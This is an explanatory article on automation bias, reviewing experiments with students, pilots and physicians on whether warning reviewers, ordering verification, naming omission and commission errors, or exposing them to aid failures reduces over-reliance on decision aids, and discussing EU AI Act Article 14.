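# Explicit instruction about automation bias and its effect on reviewer behavior

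## What automation bias is, and what reviewers are told about it

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing other available information. The aid is usually a decision aid, a system that alerts a person or recommends an action but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include cockpit warning displays and software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays or ranks job applicants. Organizations that use decision aids generally have a reviewer, such as a pilot, control-room operator or doctor, check the output before it takes effect. They also tend to address the risk of automation bias by warning reviewers about it and telling them to verify the output. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether such instruction changes what reviewers do.

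Automation bias shows up as two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, such as sending a letter with "form" typed for "from" because the spelling checker underlined nothing. A commission error is following an aid's wrong directive or recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, such as following a navigation system's direction into a one-way street despite a no-entry sign. Without the sign, the driver would not have made a commission error, because no available information would have contradicted the direction.

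The same errors occur where much more is at stake. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give an example of omission from driving in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. They also count the British Post Office scandal as automation bias, though the faulty accounting system involved no AI. In that scandal, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because people trusted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

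Complacency is related to automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two. It means monitoring or checking an automated system less than the task requires. Complacency may cause no errors for years if the aid happens to be right. But it easily leads to omission errors, since a reviewer who has stopped checking will not see what the aid failed to flag. Commission errors can happen without complacency, as when a reviewer looks at the contradicting evidence and still sides with the aid. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the mostly separate research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention playing the central part.

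### The student flight simulation

People miss things without any automation to lean on, so a count of missed events proves little by itself. It needs a comparison with people doing the same job unaided. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, described an experiment built to make that comparison. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

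Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. The screen had four quadrants. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting target circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This tracking task was continuous and took the most steady attention. A second quadrant held a map on which the aircraft moved past waypoints, shown as red and blue triangles. At each waypoint the student pressed a button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. A third quadrant held gauges. When one gauge entered its red zone, the student pressed that gauge's button, and when three were red together, the student pressed a reset button. A gauge that got no response went back to a safe value after ten seconds, so a student who was not looking could miss the event.

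The fourth quadrant was for the automated monitoring aid, which only half the students had. The aid announced events and recommended what to do. The eight flights included 100 events, of which the aid handled 88 correctly, did not announce six, and gave a wrong directive for another six. The six unannounced events tested both groups for omission errors. The six wrong directives tested for commission errors, which only students with the aid could make.

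Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), describing the published paper, gave these rates as about 41 percent and 3 percent. (The NASA report's discussion says the aided students were 65 percent accurate on these events, which does not match its own count of misses.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

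Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it, because it helped so much on the events it handled properly. An instruction that made reviewers disregard the aid would therefore remove the new errors but bring back a larger number of old ones. Reviewers need to keep using the aid while catching the minority of cases where it fails.

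The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was not completely reliable, that it could fail to detect events or give faulty information, and that all their other instruments were always accurate. All forty students later recalled that the gauges were accurate. Three reported that the aid was completely reliable, but the same three also estimated that it had failed some of the time. On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it had announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its directives had been right, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives, so ignorance that the aid could fail does not explain their errors.

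Students who estimated a higher share of wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's prose describes the relation the other way round, but the table shows the minus sign.) The students gave their estimates at the end of the session, and anyone who had caught several wrong directives would naturally report having seen more of them. The correlation may reflect only this effect, so it may not count against the reading above or show that more doubt would have protected more people.

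Aviation Today also described a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which professional pilots did no better than the students had in a laboratory game for course credit. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported a fire, and virtually every pilot shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but did not apply it when the alert appeared.

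### Four things to tell a reviewer

"We told them about it" can describe very different instructions. The experiments use four, which go progressively further:

1. The aid may fail.
2. You can check it against other information.
3. You must check it.
4. People who use such aids over-rely on them and make two particular errors, omission and commission, and this is how to avoid them.

According to Skitka, the usual training in this line of experiments had told participants only that they could verify, not that they had to. A second experiment in the same NASA report, with 144 students on the same simulator, therefore gave separate groups permission to verify, an instruction to verify, or an instruction naming the errors associated with automation bias.

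In that experiment, all the students were told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that their gauges and maps were always accurate. One group was also told that it could check the aid's directives against those indicators, and another that it must check every one. A third group received the same order to check, plus an explanation of over-reliance and both errors. If the third group does better than the group that was only permitted to check, the order alone might be responsible. The fair test of the explanation is to compare the third group with the group that received only the order.

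The instructions also differ in subject. A warning that the aid may fail concerns the machine, and the baseline students already had that information. An instruction to verify concerns the reviewer's task. Only an instruction that names the errors concerns the reviewer's own thinking, and it works only if the reviewer accepts that it applies to them.

All four use only words, unlike failure exposure, which is training in which people meet real failures of the aid. An instructor might plant a wrong directive in a practice session, let the trainee follow it, and then point to the gauge that contradicted it. A trainee who has only heard that failures occur may have seen the aid be right every time in practice, and so have received conflicting lessons. Timing matters too. The students in the baseline experiment met twelve failures, but during the test itself, when each failure was already a chance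 to make a mistake.

### Checking, catching and feeling sure

Studies of automation bias often don't distinguish between three outcomes that need to be measured separately, because an instruction can affect one without affecting another.

Verification is checking independent information before accepting the aid's output. Researchers measure it by counting clicks, pages opened or readings sampled. Detection is noticing that the aid is wrong or has failed to give a warning, and then acting correctly. People can verify without detecting the error. For example, a driver whose navigation system directs them the wrong way down a one-way street may glance at the no-entry sign but drive on, assuming that the system's map reflects a recent change. A study that counted only glances would record this as a success.

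Skitka's simulator has the opposite limitation. The computer recorded only button presses, and the gauges were always in view, so a student could check them without leaving a trace. When a student followed a wrong directive, we cannot tell from the data whether the student never looked at the gauge or looked and preferred the aid. For this reason, Skitka later ran studies with written scenarios that put the aid's advice and the gauge readings side by side, so that nobody could overlook either. The simulator study also used a generous measure of detection, counting an unannounced event as missed only if the student did nothing, so even pressing the wrong button counted as noticing.

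The remaining outcome is confidence in one's own performance, which is the easiest to collect because it only takes a questionnaire at the end of a training course. It can also be badly misleading. In the baseline experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid helped them respond accurately made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission. The aid did raise accuracy over the whole session, but students' belief in it was not a reliable sign of how they performed when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer is supposed to be useful. Students with the aid also reported putting in as much effort as those without it. Reviewers' reports of feeling more careful after a briefing are therefore weak evidence that they will catch more errors.

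European law requires awareness, which is different from all of these. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables human overseers "to remain aware" that they may come to rely on the output automatically or too heavily, in the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The clause names automation bias, which is the only psychological bias in the Act, according to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They add that the Act gives providers no explicit guidance on how to produce the awareness. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification, and argue that the article should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. A provider could meet a duty to notify with a paragraph in the user manual, and if such paragraphs do not improve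 detection, the human overseer adds much less protection than the law assumes. There is still time to settle the question, because the clause does not yet apply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I.

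## The view that naming the errors helps in part

Some researchers have concluded that instruction can reduce automation bias if it names the errors, but only for commission errors. On this view, reviewers who know how people come to follow wrong advice will follow less of it, but will still miss problems the aid does not report. The main evidence is an experiment with 144 students, which Skitka described in a NASA report and, with Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, in the journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

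### What the students did and heard

Skitka tested whether a second person watching the screen would catch what one person misses, and whether better instructions or an on-screen reminder would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, making 96 crews. They used the same simulator as in the baseline experiment, but for four flights instead of eight. During those flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, such as reporting that a gauge was in its red zone when it was not.

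Every crew heard the same caution about the aid's reliability as in the baseline experiment, and then one of three instructions:

- **Could verify.** Permission to check the aid's directives. This was the control group.
- **Must verify.** An order to check every directive.
- **Errors named.** The same order, plus the explanation of over-reliance and its two errors. The experimenters added how to avoid both: keep watching the instruments when the aid is silent, and verify its directives.

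Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it did not show which ones to doubt. It could not appear when the aid failed to announce an event.

In the two-person crews, one student, the pilot, worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring the screen, but also gave the co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Skitka had reason to expect either that two people would notice more than one person would, or that each would leave the watching to the other. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, Harkins and Szymanski asked people to watch a computer screen for brief flashes, and people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

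### Which errors fell

Only the instructions made a difference, and only to commission errors.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Standard deviation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Errors named | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

The control group's average is almost the same as the 3.92 in the baseline experiment, so the students' habit of following about two thirds of wrong directives seems stable. Naming the errors cut that by a third, but students who had just been told what commission errors are and ordered to check every directive still followed more than two of the six wrong ones on average.

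Skitka reports that the order to verify had no effect by itself. The must-verify group followed fewer wrong directives than the control group, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Scores also varied most in the must-verify group, as they would if some students obeyed the order and others ignored it, but a difference in spread this size could easily be due to chance.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and about half missed at least one. The instructions did not significantly change these results, even in the errors-named group, which had heard specific advice about these events.

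The "Verify" prompt changed neither kind of error. Since most directives were correct, students who obeyed the prompt would usually have found nothing wrong, and they may have learned to ignore it, though the experiment did not measure this. With 48 crews on each side of the comparison, the experiment would probably also have missed any benefit smaller than about one error in six.

Adding a co-pilot had no effect either. The average of 1.85 misses out of six is a miss rate of about 31 percent. If the co-pilot had watched independently and as well as the pilot, both would have missed the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, so the co-pilots were not acting as full second checkers, perhaps because of the multiplication problems or because each student relied on the other. Putting two people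 in front of a decision aid may therefore not double the amount of checking.

### Checking the statistics

The statistical test for commission errors has a problem. Skitka reports F(2, 72) = 12.80 for the effect of instruction. F is the ratio of the variation between group averages, adjusted for group size, to the variation among crews within a group. If the instructions made no difference, F would usually be close to 1, and a value as high as 12.80 would arise by chance about once in 50,000 experiments.

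That figure does not fit the averages and standard deviations that Skitka reports next to it. The recalculation below, which is not Skitka's, uses the numbers in the table above and assumes 32 crews per group (96 divided by three).

1. The average across all crews is 3.25. The could-verify group is 0.59 above it, the must-verify group 0.06 above it, and the errors-named group 0.66 below it. The squares of these distances add up to 0.79. Multiplying by 32 crews, and dividing by 2 because there are three groups, gives a numerator of 12.6.
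2. The squares of the three standard deviations are 2.59, 4.49 and 2.96. Their average, 3.35, is the denominator.
3. Dividing 12.6 by 3.35 gives an F of about 3.8.

An F of 3.8 would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, so the instructions probably did matter. But the evidence is far weaker than the printed figure suggests.

The mistake is almost certainly in the F value rather than the standard deviations. The group figures in the table combine to give a standard deviation of exactly 1.88, which is what Skitka reports for all the crews together. The full analysis also allowed for crew size, the prompt and the order of the flights, which could have made the denominator smaller. But to produce an F of 12.80, those factors would have had to account for about three quarters of the variation within the groups, and Skitka found that none of them had an effect. The F value is close to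 the numerator of 12.6, so perhaps someone copied the numerator in place of the ratio. The abstract of the journal article gives no test values to check this against.

The correction changes one important conclusion. Skitka followed the overall test with Tukey tests, which compare the groups in pairs while allowing for the number of comparisons, and reports that the errors-named group did better than both of the others. With the recalculated variation, two groups must differ by about 1.1 errors to pass a Tukey test. The errors-named group beat the control group by 1.25, which passes. It beat the must-verify group by only 0.72, which does not. (With a denominator small enough to make F 12.80, both differences would pass, so the same mistake may have affected the Tukey tests, which a simple copying error would not explain.)

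The comparison with the must-verify group is the fair test of the explanation. The difference of 0.72 errors is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a slight harm to a benefit of about 1.6 errors. An experiment would need around 100 crews per group, three times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.72.

There is still good evidence that the order and the explanation together work better than permission to check. The averages fall by 0.53 with the order and by another 0.72 with the explanation, so it is reasonable to guess that each contributes something, but the experiment cannot confirm either contribution separately.

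### How weak the omission result is

The experiment was too small to show that naming the errors has no effect on omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events, with a standard deviation of 1.81. With 32 crews per group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 1.3 errors. An instruction would therefore have had to eliminate about 70 percent of omission errors to show up reliably.

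If naming the errors reduced omission errors by a third, the same proportion as for commission errors, the drop would be about 0.6 errors, and an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. Nearly half the crews also missed no events, so they had no room to improve. The results are therefore consistent both with no benefit for omission errors and with a benefit proportionally as large as the one for commission errors.

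The team gave conflicting accounts of which error the training reduced. In both the NASA report and the journal abstract, they wrote that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. But in a 1998 conference abstract, which covered this experiment and a companion study with professional pilots, they wrote that it had reduced omission errors in the students. The conference abstract is probably wrong, because the averages for each group in the NASA report show commission errors falling, and the journal abstract, published later, gives the same result. Someone who read only the conference abstract would expect a briefing to help with omission errors, for which there is no evidence of a benefit.

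Later authors have also repeated the finding without stating its limits. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, write that participants who learned about automation bias performed better than both the control group and the must-verify group. They do not mention that the improvement was confined to commission errors. The advantage over the must-verify group also does not hold up in the recalculation.

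### The case for naming the errors

The best argument for this view is that a wrong directive can serve as a reminder to check the gauge. The directive to press a button appears on the screen at a particular moment, so a student who knows what a commission error is can make a rule of looking at the gauge before pressing. The explanation also gives the student a reason to keep to the rule when the last several directives have all been right. When the aid doesn't announce an event, nothing on the screen prompts the student to check, which may be why omission errors are harder to prevent by instruction.

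This argument works only if people follow wrong directives because they don't look at the other information. A reminder to look would do little for people who saw the gauge and trusted the aid anyway. Skitka tested this with the written scenarios. In one of them, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with varying stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and an airport either near or far away. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. When the stated reliabilities differed, most students followed the more reliable source.

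Skitka took this as encouraging, arguing that training and better displays might help if people fail to look at the gauges, but that any remedy would be very difficult to design if people gave too little weight to readings they had in front of them. The scenarios were much easier than the simulator, though, because the students had no joystick to work, did not have to find the gauge readings, and knew the exact reliability of each source, which reviewers seldom know.

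The scenarios also suggest that some commission errors come from a preference for acting, which a warning about over-reliance would not address. In a version set in a nuclear power plant, either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor should be shut down, while the other source indicated that no action was needed. Students tended to follow whichever source indicated action. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the simulator, the aid's directives were always to take some action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. The errors-named group had not been told about the preference for acting, and it may explain some of the 43 percent of wrong directives they still followed.

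Naming the errors is also inexpensive, because an organization can add a few sentences to a briefing without redesigning any equipment. The NASA report describes the training result as encouraging but preliminary, and recommends more research on both training and the design of aids and cockpits.

How much a briefing would help depends on how the aid tends to fail. In the simulator, the aid failed twelve times, half by giving wrong directives and half by not announcing events. If omission errors stayed at 1.85 in every group, the control group failed to catch about 47 percent of these failures and the errors-named group about 37 percent. The gain could be larger for an aid that fails mostly by giving bad recommendations, such as software that ranks job applicants, but this experiment gives little reason to expect any gain for an aid that fails mostly by not flagging problems, such as software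 that leaves a tumour unmarked on an X-ray.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result at work. The students flew right after the instructions and a five-minute practice session, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last even a week. The students may also have guessed from the explanation which mistakes the experimenters were counting. Skitka reports only the two kinds of error, so we do not know whether students who had heard about over-reliance also began to reject correct directives. If they did, some of the benefit would disappear in ordinary use, where most directives are correct.

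Kupfer and colleagues tested a related instruction in hiring. They asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose the best five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, first for one job and then for another. For each job, they planted three mistakes in the dashboard's ratings that participants could find only by opening an applicant's details. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information, but the instruction didn't mention people's tendency to over-rely on such systems.

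The warning led to more checking. On the first task, the warned group opened an average of about 15 of the most detailed pages on applicants' qualifications, compared with about 8 in the control group. But Kupfer and colleagues found no significant difference in how many suitable applicants the groups chose. For the first job, the averages were 4.39 out of five with the warning and 4.10 without it, and for the second job, 4.39 and 4.46. The task was probably too easy to reveal much improvement, since even unwarned participants chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. The warned participants rated their decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the control group.

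## The view that instruction does not prevent automation bias

Other researchers have concluded that people who hear about automation bias still fall into it. Their evidence comes largely from pilots, physicians and other professionals who knew that an aid could be wrong and followed it anyway. On this view, an organization that briefs its reviewers should still expect both omission and commission errors from them.

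### Pilots who remembered signs of a fire

The false engine fire that Aviation Today described comes from a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias*. The participants were pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. All of them shut down an engine, despite the reminder about the other fire indicators. Afterwards, about two thirds "remembered" at least one confirming sign that the simulator had never shown, an error the researchers called phantom memory.

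Every reminded pilot made the error, so the reminder had no visible benefit. The study had no group without the reminder, but such a group could not have done worse. The reminder was mild, though, because it told pilots what they could check without ordering them to check it or explaining why people don't. Pilots also expect to act fast in a fire, so this may be about the hardest possible test of a reminder.

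The false memories suggest one reason instruction might fail even with conscientious people. A pilot who remembers seeing a high engine temperature believes that they verified the alert. They would sincerely tell an instructor that they follow the rule about checking, and they would see no reason to change anything on the next flight. However, the pilots described their reasoning only after the event, so the study cannot show whether they believed at the time that they had seen a second sign or whether their memory supplied one later to fit what they had done.

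Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. That might mean that a sense of responsibility protects people, but that an experimenter cannot create it by telling them they are accountable. It might also mean only that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable. The comparison is weak evidence for either explanation because the researchers made it after seeing the results and grouped pilots by their own reports rather than by experimental assignment.

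### The follow-up with two-pilot crews

Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published a second study in 2001, a counterpart to the student crew experiment with 48 experienced professional pilots. It tested similar remedies, including instruction about automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify. Neither reduced the pilots' errors. How well a crew handled the test flights depended mostly on how well it had flown a control flight and on how important the event was.

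The finding that pilots did no better in pairs is weaker than it sounds. As Skitka points out, all the pilots flew in two-person crews, with no equivalent group flying alone, so the finding rests on comparing them with pilots in other studies. Phantom memories also persisted in crews, even though each pilot had a colleague who could have objected that there was no such sign.

The null result for instruction looks like a direct contradiction of the student experiment, in which naming the errors cut commission errors by a third. But 48 pilots in pairs make only 24 crews. Suppose that the researchers divided them evenly among three instructions, as Skitka did with the students, which would put eight crews in each group. Suppose also that the pilots' scores varied about as much as the students' scores. Then the following would hold:

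- If the instruction had helped the pilots exactly as much as it seemed to help the students, the experiment would have detected the benefit only about one time in four.
- To have an 80 percent chance of detection, the instruction would have had to eliminate about 70 percent of the pilots' commission errors.
- Even if the instructed and uninstructed crews had made exactly the same number of errors on average, the data would still be compatible with a true reduction of about half.

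A study of this size can rule out that a briefing prevents nearly all commission errors, but not that it prevents a third of them. The difference between the pilot and student results may therefore be due to chance.

The difference between pilots and students may also be real. Professional pilots have spent years learning to cross-check their instruments, so a few sentences of instruction may add nothing for them, while a student who has never flown is hearing the advice for the first time. If so, the pilots are the better guide to most workplaces, where reviewers already know the job. Settling the question would require repeating the experiment with pilots using several times as many crews, which is expensive because each crew consists of two airline pilots.

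### "Cannot be prevented"

The best-known statement of this view is in the abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, where Parasuraman and Manzey write that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They add that it affects both novices and experts, working alone or in teams.

The conclusion about instruction rests on two experiments, one with students and one with pilots. It is accurate to say that instruction did not "prevent" automation bias if that means no instruction stopped the errors altogether, but naming the errors did reduce commission errors among the students. If an aid gave 100 wrong directives in a year, then at the students' rates, reviewers with permission to verify would follow 64 of them, and reviewers who had heard the errors named would follow 43, which is 21 fewer errors.

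Two experiments also do not justify the word "cannot". Both tested short briefings, and the failure of a short briefing is weak evidence that a month of coaching, or practice with an aid that really fails, would not work. Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence supports the narrower claim that the instructions tried so far had not prevented automation bias.

Later writers have interpreted these few studies differently. Kate Goddard, a health informatics researcher, cites Parasuraman and Manzey for the pilot study and writes that it "implied training had no impact" on automation bias. This is a stronger claim than saying that training did not prevent the bias, because it treats the failure to find a benefit among 24 crews as evidence that there was none. Kupfer and colleagues cite only the student experiment when they discuss instruction, and present it as a success.

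Alberdi and colleagues (2009) give a more theoretical reason to doubt that telling people to be careful is enough. They argue that when people do worse with computer help, the cause may be the complicated way people decide under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. How someone uses the computer depends on the particular case, their own skill and the computer's design. For example, a radiologist may study a faint shadow on an X-ray and be unable to decide whether it is a tumour. If the software has not marked the shadow, the radiologist may take that as evidence that it is harmless, which is sensible if the software usually marks tumours. A warning not to skip the checking would not help, because the radiologist has already looked carefully.

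### A review that favoured training

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of automation bias in health care is sometimes cited against this view, as evidence that information and training help. A version of it is a chapter of Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Goddard and colleagues mainly estimated the size of the problem. They pooled the studies that allowed it and found that people were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision when given incorrect advice than when given none. In four studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases.

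There was much less evidence on remedies. Goddard concludes that training improves "appropriate reliance", which means following an aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A later chapter describes the evidence for this as strong. But the part of the review on automation bias cites only one study to support the claim that training reduces it, and comments that the benefit was mainly for commission errors, as Skitka found in students. Goddard cites the pilot study as evidence against the claim, but only second-hand. The thesis also notes that the evidence for training is clearer for complacency than for automation bias, so part of the favourable conclusion may come from studies of how closely people monitor a system rather than whether they follow bad advice.

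The case for giving users information also rests on one study, by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003). Goddard summarizes it as showing that people rely on an aid more appropriately when they know how it reasons. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. An explanation can make a machine's errors seem understandable and therefore forgivable. Participants learned about the machine, so we can't infer from the study what would happen if people learned about their own tendency to over-rely on it.

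Goddard found a little more evidence that accountability helps. In two studies, making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, unlike in the 1998 pilot study. The two reviews therefore don't clearly disagree about the facts. Both covered only a handful of experiments, which they summarized in opposite ways. Goddard acknowledges that very few studies had set out to measure how an aid's wrong advice affects its users' decisions.

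### Medical students who opened the right page

Later experiments in medicine have again shown that automation bias persists despite instruction. Lyell and colleagues, in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for simulated patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them. In some scenarios, the software correctly warned about it. In others, the software missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one, so that students could make both omission and commission errors. In the rest, students had no warnings, for comparison.

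The instructions were better than most. The researchers told the students that the warnings could be wrong, showed them how to check a drug in a reference built into the software, and told them to trust the reference if it contradicted a warning. The software recorded every page the students opened.

The students still checked less when they had the warning software. They spent about 34 percent of their time in the reference when there were no warnings, 27 percent when the warnings were wrong and 18 percent when they were right. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. Eleven students did not open the reference in any scenario.

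Checking did not always prevent errors, either. Among students who opened the page that identified the dangerous drug, 46 percent prescribed it anyway when the software had not flagged it. Without the software the figure was 35 percent, so many of these mistakes had little to do with automation. Students may have skimmed the page, or read the warning without connecting it to the patient. Similarly, about 46 percent of the students who opened the page contradicting a false warning still acted on the warning, which is a commission error.

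These figures limit what any instruction to verify could achieve. Even if an instruction led every student to open every relevant page, many would still make the error. Errors would become less common, because students who did not open the page erred more often, but the instruction would fall well short of preventing them. Students who avoided omission errors also spent a somewhat larger share of their time reading (28 percent against 25 percent), which suggests that careful reading helps more than a quick look.

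However, all 120 students received the same instructions. The experiment shows that automation bias remained after the students were instructed, but it does not show how many errors they would have made without the instructions.

### Physicians trained in AI

The same problem affects a more recent trial, whose participants had much more training than the few sentences heard by the students in Skitka's experiment. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

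Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

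| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians' first choice was right in about 62 percent of the cases with bad advice, compared with about 90 percent in the control group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the average.

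Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but their trial cannot fully separate the effect of automation bias from that of a lack of good advice. The control group received correct recommendations, and no group worked without AI. Suppose that physicians score 75 percent unaided and 85 percent with good advice. A physician who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would have to diagnose those cases unaided, and would average 80 percent over the six cases, five points below the control group, without any automation bias. Lyell and colleagues avoided this problem by including scenarios without warnings.

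The trial also did not test the effect of training, although it is easy to mistake it for such a test. In the registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Akhtar and colleagues specified that every physician would complete the training before taking part. Physicians were randomly assigned to good or bad advice, with no untrained group for comparison. The training would have halved the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points from the same errors, but achieved nothing if they would have lost 14. Determining its effect would require giving the flawed advice to both trained and untrained physicians.

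## The view that people must experience the aid failing

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have argued that people need to see an aid fail, because hearing that it can fail is not enough. In their experiments, the researchers warn everyone and tell them to check the aid, but only some participants experience a real failure before the test. Those participants have generally checked more and made fewer errors, but most of the improvement has been on the kind of failure they had already seen.

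This view starts from how people get used to a reliable aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it more and checks it less carefully. Since the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, which encourages the operator to skip the next one. A failure lowers trust and leads to more checking, and the researchers expected a single failure to outweigh many successes. If they are right, each correct answer after an initial briefing tends to weaken the briefing's effect.

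### The life-support simulation

In the Berlin experiments, each participant looks after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Its five subsystems control conditions such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and temperature, and they run by themselves until a valve, sensor or other part breaks. An alarm then comes on, and the aid displays a diagnosis. The participant decides whether to accept it and start the matching repair, which takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair does not work and the alarm stays on.

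Operators can check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the computer can record which readings each person looked at. Skitka's simulator could not do this. The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, and measured verification as the share of those readings that the person opened. Operators have less time to check because they must also write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

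The participants were mostly engineering students, and they spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand before they used the aid, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain any failure to check the aid.

### False diagnoses during practice

The group's first experiment on training, published in 2008, had 24 participants. The researchers warned all 24 that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half also saw the aid give false diagnoses during practice. In the test, this half checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the participants who had only received the warning.

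Manzey and colleagues report that five participants (about 21 percent) followed a false diagnosis in the test. They had generally checked less beforehand. But five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any. If each group had 12 people, even one error in the trained group and four in the other could easily be due to chance. The experiment is much better evidence that exposure to failures increases checking than that it reduces errors.

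People who had experienced false diagnoses became more careful about what the aid told them, but they still trusted it when it reported no fault. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) notes that they did not look at the readings any more often at those times.

### Missed alarms during practice

Bahner and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, this time with failures of the alarm instead of the diagnosis. They recruited 24 new students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. Everyone again heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it, and then practised on ten faults. The aid detected all ten for one group but missed two for the other. The students wrote down each fault they found, and the experimenter went over the results with them after each 20-minute practice unit, so nobody in the second group could overlook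 the aid's misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly. During that time, the students who had experienced missed alarms opened more readings in the quiet periods than the other students did, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The aid then failed to report the tenth fault.

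- Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent made an omission error.
- Of the students who had met missed alarms in practice, 18.2 percent did.

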